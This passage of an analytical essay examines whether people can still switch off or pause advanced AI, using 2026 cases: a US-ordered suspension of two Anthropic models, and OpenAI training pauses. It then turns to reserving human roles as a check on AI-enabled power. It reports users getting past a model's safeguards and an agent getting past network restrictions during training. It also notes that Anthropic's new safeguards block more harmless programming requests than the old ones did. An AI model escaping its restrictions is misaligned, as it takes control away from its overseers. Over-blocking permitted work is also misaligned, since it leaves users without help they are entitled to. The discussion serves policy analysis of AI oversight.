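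A better test came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is for general use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and get it to find software flaws. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

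Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order came at 5:21 in the afternoon and didn't explain the security concern in detail, and that other public models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos to some American organisations, which Bove (2026) numbered at more than 100 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The controls ended on 30 June and Fable returned the next day, after about 18 days.

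Anthropic's other models kept running throughout. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that new sessions went to the user's default model or to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while open Fable sessions ended in an error and other companies' software could no longer reach Fable. Fable had also been available to customers for only three days, so few could have built much on it.

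Those customers, including foreign ones who had no say in the dispute, suffered much of the harm. Some of the effects outlasted the suspension, because Anthropic's new safeguards block more harmless programming requests than the old ones did. Anthropic lost sales and now has a reason to stay on good terms with the government. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the restrictions.

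The episode is fairly good evidence that a government can still get a leading AI switched off. A company worth close to a trillion dollars obeyed a single letter at once. But the company wanted to obey, the AI did nothing to resist, and an adequate replacement was already running. If the government had feared a fault shared by all of Anthropic's models, the replacement would have had to be switched off too.

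The Mythos shutdown also showed that the American government could stop the model for everyone in the world, while a European government that thought it dangerous could at most have stopped its use at home. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first time Washington had effectively used its power to cut other countries off from American AI. *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) called it a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that European businesses had no ready alternative. In a survey that Birchall cites, 43% of British organisations still put cost and performance ahead of such worries.

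OpenAI's two pauses, by contrast, mainly affected AI that customers didn't yet have. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward it for success. tbreak reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns.

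The second pause came after an agent got past network restrictions during training on 20 September. An automatic safety switch failed to stop the run, and staff had to stop it by hand two and a half hours after an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed a fix and tried to break its own defences again.

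| Interruption | What stopped | What could continue | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Both models, at first for every customer | Anthropic's other models | Customers and Anthropic |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs | OpenAI, through delay |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Work with its less capable models | OpenAI, and anyone who needed those models to use tools |

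These cases suggest that pausing training will remain practical for longer than switching off AI already in use. A hospital that relies on this year's model can keep using it while the developer delays the next one. But the developer bears the burden of the delay and loses ground if its rivals keep training. A training pause also does nothing about a dangerous model that people already depend on.

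In 2026, nobody had to switch off an AI that had replaced the people who used to do its work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills once they think AI will take over a job, even before it does. If a profession takes on no new members and 5% leave each year, half are gone in about fourteen years. People could still turn the AI off, but few would be left who could do its work. Governments could find out how well they would cope without AI by deliberately turning some systems off for a day, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

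### Power that doesn't come from work

Influence doesn't come only from being useful, and plenty of people who do no work have power now. Pensioners supply little labour and pay less tax than they did when they worked, but they vote in large numbers and governments spend heavily on them. Shareholders can dismiss the managers of a company they have never visited. A government will usually obey a judge even though she commands no troops.

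Pensioners keep their rights after they stop working, which is a good objection to the idea that people will lose their rights as soon as they lose their jobs. But pensioners have working relatives, and today's workers support pensions because they expect to be old themselves. Pensioners are therefore only partial evidence about a society in which nobody works.

Mohseni's objection that laws need somebody to enforce them also applies to votes, shares and court rulings. If AI systems enforce them, their effect depends heavily on whose instructions the systems follow.

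AI could even strengthen voters in this respect. Human officials sometimes delay a policy they dislike or do favours for their friends, and an AI that reliably followed the law would do neither. Forethought recommends building AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to seize power. These measures would restore some of the division of power that human soldiers and officials have provided. They require a government willing to limit itself, so they are easier to adopt before anyone has a loyal AI army.

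Another reply is that laws can require humans to fill certain roles, such as judges, jurors and officers who authorise the use of force. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace anyone who holds out against AI. That is a serious danger for a company acting alone, but a law that covers every company in a country puts none of them at a disadvantage to domestic rivals.

Competition between countries is harder to escape, and it matters more when economies grow faster. If such rules cut a country's growth from 7% a year to 5%, its economy will be about 17% smaller after ten years than it would have been without them. Most countries could accept that. In Binder's fully automated economy, output doubles about every year. If the rules slowed this to a doubling every two years, then after ten years the country would produce one thirty-second as much as a rival without them, and it might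 not be able to defend itself.

A country doesn't have to reserve many jobs for people to keep a check on power, though. In the example of the ruler with ten places, two people who could refuse were enough to bring her down, and she gave up very little by keeping them. But two people are easy to bribe or frighten, and a judge who has five minutes to approve an AI's decision can't properly review it. Reserved jobs would protect the public better if many people held them, if different bodies appointed them, and if they had the time and information to say no. One way to test whether they could refuse would be to count how often they overruled the AI.
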